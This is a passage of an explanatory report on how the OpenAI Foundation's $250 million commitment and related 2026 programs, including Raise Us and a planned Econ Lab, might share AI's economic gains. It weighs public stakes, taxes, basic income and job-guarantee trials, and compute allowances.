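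OpenAI once had a rule like this. From 2019 it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the limits with the Foundation's shares and warrant, which give the public no legal right to any of the money.

Other proposals tax the use of AI rather than profits. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, would be easy to calculate because companies already bill customers by the token. But customers would probably bear much of the cost, and the tax would fall on a struggling clinic as well as a rich bank. In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots similarly to human workers. Tax officials would have to decide what counts as a robot and which jobs it replaced, much as TAA investigators had to decide whether imports caused a layoff.

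### Tax rates that adjust automatically

Alaska's fund already has a simple version of the automatic adjustment that Siddarth and Zaremba suggested. When oil prices rise, royalties rise too, and the state has to save more, with no new vote needed.

The choice of indicator affects when a surcharge raises money. In recessions, profits usually fall faster than pay, so the labor share tends to rise. A surcharge tied to a low labor share would then shrink, sparing weak companies but leaving less money for benefits when more people needed help. A government could save the revenue in a fund during good years and spend it in bad ones.

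Unemployment is easier to understand and statisticians publish it sooner. According to Huamani, the tiers in Anthropic's framework correspond to national unemployment rates of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. Basic income and sovereign wealth funds belong to the last tier. In October 2026 unemployment was still below the 5% threshold.

Unemployment would be a poor trigger for sharing gains, though. If AI held down wages without causing layoffs, the unemployment rate could stay below 5% while the labor share fell sharply. And if the public has to buy its stake, shares may be far more expensive by the time the need is obvious. A law could use several indicators, but companies and politicians would then have more to dispute.

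### Capital flight

Companies and investors may avoid a country that taxes them heavily. Sanders calls the 50% tax one-time, but new companies would also owe it once they passed the $200 million threshold. Investors in American AI startups would have to expect the public to take half the stock of any that succeeded. Unlike Norway under its cash-flow tax, the US government would not share the cost of those that failed.

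The threshold could also lead founders to limit sales, split the business or move it abroad, because a company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its equity.

Supporters can point to the bill's rules for companies that change their legal home, which Leddy describes. The United States also has customers, data centers and engineers that an AI company would struggle to replace. A government could go further and base a tax on where customers live, which moving the head office would not change. These measures would make it harder for existing companies to leave, but they would not persuade anyone to start a new company in America. A lower rate, phased in as a company grew, would address that problem better than tougher penalties.

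A voluntary donation carries little risk of capital flight, because each company decides what to give. But companies that give nothing keep all their stock, so OpenAI's shareholders may be reluctant to give up 5% if competitors do not follow.

### A public stake in lax regulation

The government also decides how strictly to regulate AI companies, and it might go easier on a company it partly owned. Axios pointed out in July that a stake would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The reported offer came days after Washington had delayed such a release. The donation was meant to secure good relations with the administration and limit political damage, according to *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language account of the Financial Times report.

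In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. If millions of people received an AI dividend, a president might find it hard to let one of the companies fail. A public stake could also hurt rivals. David Sherman of io.net, which sells access to computing power, told Axios that a stake would amount to a government stamp of approval for one company.

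A partial reply is that the government already benefits when companies do well, since the federal corporate tax takes 21% of taxable profits, and few people think this makes all regulation impossible. The sums are also modest compared with the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. But a fund that held only a few AI companies would give officials a stronger reason to favor particular firms than the corporate tax does, because the tax covers every industry.

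Good design can reduce the conflict between owning companies and regulating them. Norway's fund invests abroad and spreads its money widely, so the government does not regulate most of the companies it partly owns. An American fund could hold shares without votes, leave decisions to independent managers and sell most of its AI stock to buy a broader range of investments. That would fit OpenAI's call for diversified assets in its April paper, but not Sanders's plan, which needs votes to influence how companies develop AI.

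### Payments that depend on share prices

An AI fund's value could fall as quickly as it rose. OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion in its autumn funding round at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language report. After investors sold off AI stocks, it accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion and planned to raise up to $20 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion at that valuation, $7.5 billion less than at the original target.

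If AI companies lost value, the fund would bear half of the loss because it would own half of each company. If share prices dropped by 50%, the $1,029 payment would drop to about $515 unless the fund sold shares faster. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses rather than the federal government. That is right only in that taxpayers would not lose money they had put in, since the government would not have paid for the shares.

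Supporters of government stakes can cite Intel, whose shares rose by nearly 400% between the government's purchase and July 2026. But that is one success during a boom in chip stocks, so it offers little evidence of how such stakes would perform in a bust.

Basing payments on a fund's average value over several years, as Alaska does, makes them steadier. Suppose a fund is worth $100 billion for four years and $50 billion in the fifth. Five percent of the latest value is $2.5 billion, but 5% of the five-year average is $4.5 billion, or 9% of what the fund has left. The fund can afford this if prices recover, but if they don't, it has to cut payments later. A fund that people rely on for income would therefore also need to own many assets besides AI stocks.

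## Cash, jobs and computing power as ways to share the gains

The money that a fund or a tax raises could go to people as cash, or it could pay for jobs or computing power. Of the options Siddarth and Zaremba listed, researchers know most about cash, partly because the nonprofit that is now the OpenAI Foundation helped pay for one of the largest American trials of it.

### Cash payments in Texas and Illinois

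A basic income is a regular payment that people get whether or not they work and can spend as they like. It is universal if everyone gets it. OpenResearch is a nonprofit that grew out of the startup accelerator Y Combinator while Sam Altman was Y Combinator's president. It tested a basic income with low-income people from November 2020 to October 2023.

The 3,000 participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago, including some rural counties. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000 $50 a month. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by 40%. The invitations offered only "$50 or more", and everyone received $50 a month until the lottery, which helped keep people in the study. About 96% were still answering the main survey near the end.

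Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that guaranteed income payments led people to work somewhat less. According to their January 2026 revision, recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and their participation in the labor market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's; the 2024 version put the gap at $1,500. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's pay fell, because low-wage pay was rising quickly at the time.

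Recipients' partners reduced their hours by about as much as recipients did. For each dollar of cash, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in cash than the comparison group, so the average household's total income was still about $8,200 a year higher.

There was little sign that recipients used the security of the payments to find better jobs, study or start businesses, three things supporters of basic income often hope for. Recipients who were out of work stayed out 0.8 months longer, on top of an average of 7.8 months, but the jobs they found were no better, and the researchers could rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to do it. The payments had no significant effect on college degrees, although the estimates were larger for younger people.

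They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Rest is worth something to the 17% of participants who had a second job when the trial began. *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* (Baggott, 2024) describes a single mother of eight who had been driving a school bus and working with disabled adults. The payments gave her time to watch almost a whole movie each week.

Recipients spent nearly all the money as it came in, on things like rent, food and transportation. About 1% went to gambling, tobacco and alcohol. Their physical health did not improve, even by measures that used blood samples (DiFeliciantonio, 2024, *Study*, San Francisco Chronicle). Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second and third years, according to OpenResearch, as quoted by Futurism. People may have got used to the money, or it may have mattered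 more in the first year because of the pandemic.

In a later paper, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues found that parents who got $1,000 a month spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. Any benefit to the children may take years to appear. The researchers have asked participants for permission to follow their official records for 30 years, which may show whether the children benefit.

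Other recent American trials paid less and mostly found smaller effects on work. Vivalt and colleagues compare theirs with several of them.

| Trial | Payment | Length | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 3 years | One to two fewer hours a week |
| Compton Pledge, California | About $450 a month | 2 years | Moderate fall in other income |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | $400 a month | 10 months | No significant effect |
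| Baby's First Years, four US cities | $333 a month | 6 years | No effect found on mothers' employment |

Alaska's dividend, which is smaller still, did not reduce employment either. Small payments seem to barely affect work, and payments closer to a living income seem to reduce it a little. But the trials also differed in whom they paid and when, so payment size may not explain all of the difference.

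### Who paid for the OpenResearch trial

Payments to both groups totaled almost $40 million, though accounts differ slightly on who provided the money. Baggott attributes $24 million of it to OpenAI. DiFeliciantonio reports that OpenResearch received more than $20 million from Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit together. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent, and helping* credits Altman personally with $14 million.

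These figures are consistent if the nonprofit gave about $10 million and Altman gave the rest, which the nonprofit's tax returns support. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) lists $10.25 million in grants, up from $150,000 the year before. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023) includes "a comprehensive basic income study" among the projects the nonprofit had sponsored. The nonprofit gave this money from its own funds, but years before the $250 million commitment, and it is not part of that commitment.

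Other donors included Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, who gave $15 million, and Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, who gave $6.5 million. Two federal agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, paid for some of the research. Altman had favored basic income for years, but the researchers published results that gave its supporters little encouragement. They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to select only favorable findings.

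### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

GiveDirectly, an American charity that sends cash to poor households, is running a much longer trial in rural Kenya. It divided 295 villages at random into four groups. In 44 villages, every adult gets about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages got the same monthly amount for two years, households in 71 villages got a lump sum of about $500 per adult, and 100 villages got nothing.

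In 2023, the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and colleagues reported on the first two years. People who got cash did not work less overall, but many moved from paid jobs into running their own small businesses. The lump sums and the 12-year payments both led to more new businesses than the two-year payments did.

By then, the 12-year and two-year groups had received identical amounts, so the difference must have come from what people expected. Those who could count on ten more years of money were more willing to invest. Some joined savings clubs, whose members pool their monthly payments and take turns receiving the pot. This is good evidence that a long-term claim to payments can change behavior in ways a short-term one does not.

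It is weaker evidence about what Americans would do. In a village where few people can borrow, a small sum may be all someone needs to open a shop. A laid-off accountant in Chicago faces different obstacles, and in the OpenResearch trial far larger payments did not lead to more businesses.

### Basic income if demand for labor falls for good

In both trials, people who wanted work could still hope to find it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is concerned about an economy in which many cannot. In a June 2026 essay, he proposed better data on job losses and incentives for companies to slow them. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, he wrote, governments will probably have to go further and provide "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" (quoted in Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Huamani reported that Anthropic was putting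 $200 million into research on AI's economic effects, including trials of public policies.

If there are too few jobs for everyone who wants one, a person who stops looking makes it easier for someone else to find one. The usual objection to basic income, that people will work less, is therefore much weaker in that economy.

Cost remains a serious problem. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would take roughly $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government now spends. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a similar benchmark, a basic income costing 11% of national income. In its model, AI would have to become about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation before the government's current share of AI profits could cover the payments. If the government took a third of the profits, 3.2 times would be enough. For payments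 costing 5% of national income, AI would have to be about 3.3 times as productive at the government's current share, or 1.9 times if it took a third.

Amodei's wording would allow a narrower program. Paying the same amount to 25 million people who could not find work would cost $300 billion a year. But officials would have to decide who qualified, and people might lose the money if they took a job, unlike with the OpenResearch payments.

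A payment also has to grow with the economy to remain a meaningful share of average income. A basic income of $12,000 is a fifth of an average income of $60,000. If average income quadruples and the payment stays the same, it falls to a twentieth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue for tying the payment to total output or, if AI can do all essential work, to income from capital. They expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases, so putting a formula in law would not guarantee those increases permanently.

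### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

A job guarantee offers paid work to anyone who has been unemployed for long enough. People who take it earn a wage and also get some of the other benefits of work, such as company and a routine.

Marienthal, a former textile settlement near Vienna, is famous among social scientists for a 1930s study of what happened to its people after the mill closed. From October 2020 to March 2024, the Public Employment Service of Lower Austria ran a job guarantee throughout Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. INET Oxford's *World's first universal job guarantee boosts wellbeing and eliminates long-term unemployment* reports that it was open to every resident who had been unemployed for more than 12 months, although one of the evaluators' presentations gives the threshold as nine months.

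People first got up to eight weeks of training. The service then found or created a job to suit each person's health and skills, according to *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2022). Some people took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers. Others joined a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry, and a few worked on projects they had designed themselves. Anyone could refuse a job without penalty.

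Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the program, randomly assigned the first participants to start at once or a few months later. They also compared participants with similar unemployed people in other towns, and the two methods gave very similar results. Participants had higher incomes and more financial security. They were happier, felt more in control of their lives and had more meaningful contact with other people.

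The claim that the program eliminated long-term unemployment is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who accepts a guaranteed job stops counting as unemployed. More informatively, Kasy and Lehner found that total unemployment fell by only slightly less than long-term unemployment, so the program did not simply push other residents out of work. It might still have affected job seekers in neighboring towns or in Vienna, where many local people work.

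Before their jobs began, future participants also reported better well-being and higher social status than similar people in other towns. A promise of work seems to have some value in itself if people believe it.

Austrian officials budgeted about €7.4 million for the program. They estimated that each place would cost just under €30,000 a year, about what a year of one person's unemployment already cost the state in spending and lost taxes. If that is right, the extra cost to the government was small. WU Vienna reports that the European Union provided €23 million for more pilots.

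An American version might pay $30,000 a year in wages and spend another $10,000 per person on supervision and materials. A million jobs would then cost $40 billion a year, far less than a universal basic income. The Foundation's entire $250 million would pay for 6,250 jobs for one year.

A larger program would have to find a lot of useful work, which is harder than sending payments. The work also has to suit the person, and gardening may not suit a former bookkeeper with a bad back. But a town usually has tasks that nobody pays for, such as visiting isolated older people, and residents may prefer a person to do some of them even if a machine could. INET Oxford (2023) argues that a job guarantee and cash payments can work together because they serve different people.

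### A share of computing power

Altman has become less enthusiastic about cash. TechSpot reported that in 2024 he suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", meaning a share of the computing power that runs some future AI model. People could use it, sell it or donate it to, for example, cancer researchers. Altman did not work out the details. Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that in May 2026 Altman said a fixed cash payment would not meet the need, and that he preferred collective ownership, "in compute or in equities or something else".

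People could receive computing power as an allowance, such as a monthly number of tokens to spend on AI models. A freelance translator might use the tokens to run their business, and a retired person might sell them. Alternatively, people could own part of the data centers and collect rent from whoever uses the chips, which would be much like owning shares.

A computing allowance works like a voucher, so it will often be worth less to the recipient than the same amount in cash. Suppose each person gets $100 of computing a month, and someone who needs only $20 of it sells the rest at a 25% discount, for $60. That person ends up with $80 of value instead of $100. The discount could be steep, because millions of people would be trying to sell at the same time, perhaps to a few large buyers.

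Falling prices are another danger. If the price of computing halves each year, a fixed allowance worth $100 today will sell for $12.50 in three years. It will still run the same programs, but selling it will bring in much less money for expenses such as rent. A fixed percentage of all computing capacity would hold its value better, because it would grow as companies built more data centers.

Growiec and colleagues' model also favors owning hardware. Once AI can do all essential work in the model, software becomes abundant, the machines that run it become the bottleneck, and most income goes to the owners of computers and robots. They discuss a related proposal in which the state auctions permits to build such machines and pays the revenue to citizens as a dividend, so people would share in the value of computing without having to trade computing power.

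According to Business Insider, the hope behind Altman's idea is that a unit of a powerful model might one day be more valuable than money. But if people can buy computing freely, the same value in cash is at least as good, since they can also spend it on groceries. A computing allowance would be better than cash only if money could not buy enough computing, perhaps because companies reserved it for their largest customers. A guaranteed minimum could then matter a lot to a small clinic or a student.

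People would also depend on whoever ran the computers. A company might retire a model, change its terms or close an account. Weeks argues that private schemes of this kind risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations. Unlike a company's voluntary offer, a law could give people enforceable rights to their share.

Nobody appears to have tested compute shares for the general public. The closest precedent in OpenAI's 2023 tax return is more than $15 million in grants and credits for using its models, which went to nonprofits and researchers. Those groups had projects that needed AI, so their experience is weak evidence about ordinary households. The Foundation could run a cheap first test by offering people a choice between credits and various amounts of cash. If most people chose $30 in cash over $100 of credits, that would be strong evidence against compute shares.

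### Public services and ownership of capital

Public services can solve problems that cash cannot. OpenResearch concluded that money alone could not make up for a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing. If a town has 200 childcare places and 300 families who want one, giving every family $500 a month may only raise the price. Spending the same money on a new center would create places. But families without young children would get nothing from it, and cash lets people decide what they need most.

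The value of people's capital holdings grows with the economy, without anyone having to raise a payment. Growiec and colleagues consider capital ownership one of the most promising ways to reduce inequality if AI takes over most work. They add that people must not be able to sell their holdings, because those short of money might sell at once and ownership would become concentrated again.

When Altman met Sanders in June, he said he wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support a 50% stake (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*). In October, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of its shares, if its stockholders approve. Diamandis (2026), in *You’re Going to Own a Piece of AI*, cites reports that value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At those values, the stake would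 be worth $75 billion to $100 billion, and paying out 4% of it a year would give each American about $9 to $12.

### What pilots cannot show about a whole economy

The OpenResearch trial gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people across 19 counties. That was too few to affect rents in Dallas or wages in Chicago. If every adult in both cities got the money, landlords might charge more, especially where builders could not add homes quickly. Employers might have to raise pay to attract people who could afford to turn down a bad job. A large job guarantee could also raise wages by giving people an alternative to the worst private jobs.

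As with wage insurance, a trial has to cover much of an area to measure such effects. In another GiveDirectly program in Kenya, the economists Dennis Egger, Edward Miguel and colleagues studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 households. The payments equaled about 15% of the local economy, yet prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, and neighbors who got nothing also benefited because recipients spent more at local businesses. This is encouraging, but the money came from abroad, so nobody nearby had to spend less to provide it, as with Alaska's oil-funded dividend.

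Taxes also change how cash payments affect work. Suppose a country pays every adult $12,000 a year and funds it with a 20% income tax. An electrician who earns $60,000 pays $12,000 in tax and gets $12,000 back. She is no richer, but she now keeps only 80 cents of each extra dollar she earns, so she has less reason to work overtime. The OpenResearch trial didn't capture this effect because participants got the money without any new tax.

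The trial also lasted only three years, and OpenResearch repeatedly reminded participants of the end date. Few people would give up a career for money that was about to stop. The fall in earnings grew as the trial went on, so a permanent payment might reduce work by more. It might also encourage a young person to begin a long degree. Kenya's 12-year payments are a better test of how people respond to permanent payments, though they too depend on a charity keeping its promise. A national program would depend on voters and legislators, who can cut it, as happened in Alaska.

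The choice of participants is another limit. The OpenResearch trial left out people over 40, people on disability benefits and residents of subsidized housing. It also left out most professionals, because household income could not exceed three times the poverty line. A programmer who loses a $120,000 salary might respond to $1,000 a month differently from someone who has always earned $25,000.

A trial of whole towns would answer more of these questions but cost far more. Paying $1,000 a month to every adult in an American town with 20,000 adults would cost $240 million a year, almost the entire $250 million commitment. In rural Kenya, the same sum could pay 20,000 people $22.50 a month for over 40 years. The Foundation could learn a great deal about permanent payments there, but much less about how they would affect American office workers, rents or taxes.

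## How the program was built from June to December 2026

By early December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not publicly linked any trial of cash payments, or any other project, to the $250 million. Web and news searches up to that point found no grant, open call, partnership or pilot under the program's name. On 1 October the Foundation's home page listed six recent posts, on voice technology, health data, forecasts for small farmers, a new board member, hiring and the civil society program.

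The Foundation may have approved grants without announcing them. Under the schedule that Siddarth and Zaremba set in May, it had until the end of December to announce its first initiatives. It had publicly connected only one step to the commitment, a job advertisement for the head of a research group called the Econ Lab.

### Raise Us

The Foundation backed Raise Us, a large program for workers, during these months. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched the nonprofit on 25 June, four weeks after the Foundation's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) described Raise Us as a $500 million effort to help states and employers prepare workers for AI. Quartz (2026) named the OpenAI Foundation as one of four "anchor partners", along with Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. It is unclear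 how much of the $500 million came from the Foundation, or whether that money was part of the $250 million.

Raise Us plans to test support for people who are between jobs, as well as training that changes with employers' needs. It also wants to give companies incentives to retrain their staff and move them into other roles, according to Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). For example, a state might cover part of what an insurer spends on training claims clerks for its fraud team. As with wage insurance, some of the money would go to companies that would have retrained staff anyway, so a trial would need a comparison group of employers without the incentive.

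The first partner states are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Raise Us intends to judge itself by whether people get and keep good jobs, rather than how many enroll, and to pass successful ideas on to governments. Both aims are close to what Siddarth and Zaremba proposed. If the Foundation counts its contribution toward the $250 million, Raise Us would be the first known recipient.

Several other programs from 2026 address similar issues but have no apparent link to the commitment. The Foundation has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation on city services and a second People-First AI Fund. OpenAI, the company, introduced an Economic Research Exchange for outside researchers in June (OpenAI, 2026) and funded think tanks in August (Chalfant, 2026).

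### The Econ Lab

In its advertisement for a head of the Econ Lab, the OpenAI Foundation introduces the job by citing the $250 million but does not say how much of it the lab would get. The lab would look for policies that might help if AI can do most valuable work at least as well as people. The Foundation argues that the usual economic tools probably won't be good enough in that case.

Economists often use past automation as a guide to what will happen to wages. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and offices, where employers still needed them. If AI could also do the new jobs, that history would be a poor guide. But economists disagree about how likely this is, and a lab that hired only people who expected it might overlook simpler explanations for what was happening in the labor market.

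The planned hires suggest that the Foundation wants some disagreement. Its three examples are an economist with practical experience, a specialist in growth or economic theory, and a leading thinker on gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy and government as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on them. For instance, a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies might pay less attention to what its citizens want. Siddarth and Zaremba have a related concern, that workers will lose bargaining power if the labor share falls.

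The head would run what the Foundation calls a portfolio of bets, meaning separate projects that need not fit one theory. The head would close those that failed and put more into those that succeeded. The advertisement suggests bringing together economists who take the prospect of human-level AI seriously, developing new economic frameworks, and building "world-simulators".

In a world-simulator, each AI agent could play a household or a company with its own money, skills and goals. Every simulated month, the households would decide whether to work and what to buy, and the companies would decide whom to hire and what to charge. The program would add up these decisions to get wages, prices and profits, which would become the starting point for the next month. Researchers could then run the same economy again with a new policy, such as a public dividend, and compare the results.

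In principle, a simulation could show effects on rents and wages that small pilots miss, because it can include every tenant and landlord in a city. But the results are useful only if the simulated agents behave like real people. The AI model may also have been trained on reports of earlier basic income trials and simply repeat their results. A fairer test would be to simulate a trial that is still running, publish the prediction, and compare it with the trial's results when they come out.

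The advertisement does not set rules for choosing between work inside the lab, grants, fellowships and research contracts. A simulator that needs years of engineering might suit a permanent team. Research on whether to tax AI companies would probably be more credible from a university, because the Foundation owns a large stake in an AI company. A fellowship would let the lab try an unusual idea for a year without committing to more.

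The head would have a lot of freedom. The Foundation wants the head to give its leaders enough information to trust the portfolio without reviewing every proposal. It also wants someone who can turn down "smart, credentialed people" and has handled politically sensitive work. The head would hold regular lab meetings and have researchers criticize one another's work, to keep the projects connected. The advertisement doesn't mention outside reviewers or a promise to publish results, but in May Siddarth and Zaremba promised that the Foundation would share what it learned.

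Salaries would use little of the $250 million. If the head and three colleagues each earned $600,000, the top of the head's salary range, their pay would come to $2.4 million a year, or about 1% of the total. The lab's cost would depend mostly on its grants and computing power.

The lab mainly serves the program's work on sharing gains. Siddarth and Zaremba discussed economic simulations under that heading in May, and the lab's central question is about an economy in which the transition measures might no longer be enough. Its forecasts could also improve measurement. Displaced workers would benefit only indirectly, if a government adopted a policy the lab had helped design.

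The Foundation had apparently not named a head by early December. The job does not appear on two versions of its careers page that seem to date from November. The Foundation may have filled it without an announcement, paused the search or dropped the idea.

### A separate program or part of AI Resilience

The Foundation has been inconsistent about where its work on jobs belongs. In March it listed jobs as one of the four fields for the $1 billion, but in June Zaremba called the jobs work a separate program. He left jobs off his list of first topics for AI resilience, which makes sense if another team was handling them.

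By August the separate program was less visible. On 20 August the OpenAI Foundation published a post about hiring for more than 20 roles. The post repeated the $1 billion goal from March but named only AI resilience, life sciences and civil society as areas for the money. It introduced that list with "including", so jobs could still have been a fourth area. None of the roles it described was for work on jobs or the economy.

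The Econ Lab advertisement described "the future of the economy" as part of the AI Resilience team's work and still listed jobs among the fields for the $1 billion. It referred to four Foundation programs but named only three, none of them specifically about jobs. The home page on 1 October had the same three priorities as the August post, and the careers page that seems to date from November had no heading for jobs either.

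The simplest explanation is that the Foundation moved at least the research side of the program into AI Resilience, although it has not announced this. The move could work well for the Econ Lab, because its economists would be close to colleagues who follow what AI models can do and could adjust their forecasts as the models improved.

The arrangement is less suited to helping displaced workers. The home page describes AI Resilience as support for "practical technical solutions", an odd description of wage insurance or a job guarantee. Those programs need people who know how state agencies pay benefits and how to run a trial across several towns. The careers page, apparently from November, lists openings in biosecurity and model safety but none for a specialist in employment programs. The Foundation may already employ such specialists, or it may plan to rely on partners such as Raise Us.

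It is also unclear where to send a proposal. A state labor department that wanted to test wage insurance would find no jobs program on the home page. AI Resilience might be the right place to ask, but that isn't obvious from its listed priorities.

### AI resources for grantees

Besides money, the Foundation plans to give its grantees AI resources, by which it means work that AI systems can do for them. This could be access to a model, a supply of tokens or time on rented chips. Another job advertisement, OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources*, describes a new team within AI Resilience. Its director, Lennart Heim, a researcher known for work on computing power and AI policy, was looking for at least two program officers.

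The team would get some of these resources from OpenAI, the company, which already has to supply AI models under the California memorandum. The Foundation is also considering buying or renting computing power from other suppliers, and wants the team to prepare for possible shortages. In a shortage, a small nonprofit might not be able to afford enough computing power, and a funder with long-term contracts could help.

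Many recipients of a computing allowance might be better off with cash. Two of the Foundation team's research questions are whether direct access creates more value than cash and how much AI an organization can use. A legal aid office with no technical staff, for example, might barely use a large allowance until someone built a tool for its lawyers.

Economic research could be a good use for these resources because simulations need a lot of computing. Suppose a simulator has 10,000 agents that each make one decision a month for ten years, and each decision takes 2,000 tokens. One run would use 2.4 billion tokens and cost $2,400 at $1 per million tokens. Researchers might need hundreds of runs to compare policies and check that results were stable.

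The advertisement mentions biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety as fields that AI could improve, but gives no example involving jobs. In November, the OpenAI Foundation still appeared to be recruiting program officers for the team, according to its careers page. The Foundation had not publicly linked any AI resources to a grantee funded from the $250 million.

### The invitation to share experiences

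Siddarth and Zaremba hoped the answers to their May invitation would reveal things that formal research misses. They called the invitation an early step toward broader ways for the public to contribute.

Neither Zaremba's June essay nor the August hiring post mentions how many people replied, what they wrote or whether the answers changed any plans. By comparison, OpenAI reported how many responses it received to its April policy paper within about two months.

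Such answers can be useful even though they don't come from a representative sample. A freelance translator might say that clients still call but now pay only for corrections to machine translations. Neither unemployment figures nor announced job cuts would show that change. The Foundation could not tell from a few hundred such stories how common the problem was, but it could use them to choose questions for a proper survey or decide which workers a pilot should include.

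## Related aid launched by the Foundation and the company in 2026

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI, the company, launched several other programs that are easy to mistake for part of the $250 million. Most help charities, city governments or farmers use AI. Raise Us is the most relevant to displaced workers and has raised the most money, but the Foundation is only one of about 30 original funders.

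### Who pays for Raise Us

Reports of Raise Us's launch differ on whether the OpenAI Foundation or the company contributed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, lists OpenAI among the "AI labs preparing to go public" that gave money, which would mean the company contributed. Raise Us's launch release, published by the Rockefeller Foundation, names the OpenAI Foundation as an anchor partner. ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) and Chalfant's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* (2026) also name the Foundation.

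Altman runs the company, but in the release he said the Foundation was proud to support Raise Us, so the Foundation is almost certainly the donor. The Times probably used "OpenAI" loosely for both the company and the Foundation.

Raise Us is seeking $1 billion in commitments spread over several years and had secured a little over half by its launch. According to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026), the total passed $735 million on 29 October, after Apple, AT&T, Google, Walmart and the Bezos family joined. These are promises, so some of the money may not arrive for years.

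Raise Us does not disclose individual donations. If the original funders split the first $500 million equally, each share would be about $17 million, but anchor partners probably promised more. The Foundation's gift could come from its wider $1 billion plan rather than the $250 million.

Raise Us also has a policy lab that will recommend changes to governments and employers, and it has promised not to fund the lab with corporate money. It is unclear whether that rules out money from the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a charity but is listed in the launch release among "leading technology companies".

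### What Raise Us is testing

Most of the budget is for pilots, which about 15 staff members and consultants will oversee. Raise Us works through governors because states largely control workforce programs, community colleges and the tax incentives that can influence whether employers retrain people.

Maryland has the most detailed plans. The governor's office expects the partnership to expand the state's existing Service Year Option into sectors such as health care and education. Participants, who are recent high school graduates, would get paid experience in fields that are short of staff. This could help young people who can't find a first job, but it wouldn't help older workers who have been displaced.

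Raise Us also plans a competitive fund in Maryland for new ways of helping people change careers, and an accelerator for displaced workers who want to start a business. In the OpenResearch trial, $1,000 a month did not lead more people to start businesses. An accelerator usually adds advice and contacts, so it would test whether a lack of those had held people back.

Raise Us is supporting Arkansas LAUNCH, an AI platform that suggests courses and careers to students and job seekers and connects them with employers. Judging by the Swedish trial, the platform will help most if it points people to specific vacancies. *CT redoubles efforts to equip workforce for AI economy* (Lockhart, 2026) reports that Connecticut also has big plans for training. Governors Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Spencer Cox of Utah described their partnerships in more general terms at the launch.

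The most interesting plans for displaced workers are for wage insurance and short-time compensation, which Raise Us wants to test with academic researchers. Axios listed wage insurance among the policies the four states would test, but the Times said in June that Raise Us hoped to offer it. No state appears to have started paying wage insurance by early December.

Short-time compensation pays part of a worker's unemployment benefit when an employer cuts hours instead of jobs. Suppose an insurer needs 20% less work from 50 claims clerks. It could lay off ten of them, or move all 50 to a four-day week while the state pays each clerk a fifth of the weekly benefit. At the average benefit of about $390, that would be $78 a week. This works well when demand is likely to recover. If AI has permanently taken over a fifth of the work, the payments only delay the layoffs, although the clerks could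 use the extra day to train for another job.

Microsoft says it has a promising model for moving employees into other roles. Its entry-level lawyers train in different parts of the company and learn to use AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thinks this could work for almost any job. That is optimistic, because a large software company has many other jobs a lawyer could do, while a call center may have few for an agent whose calls AI now answers.

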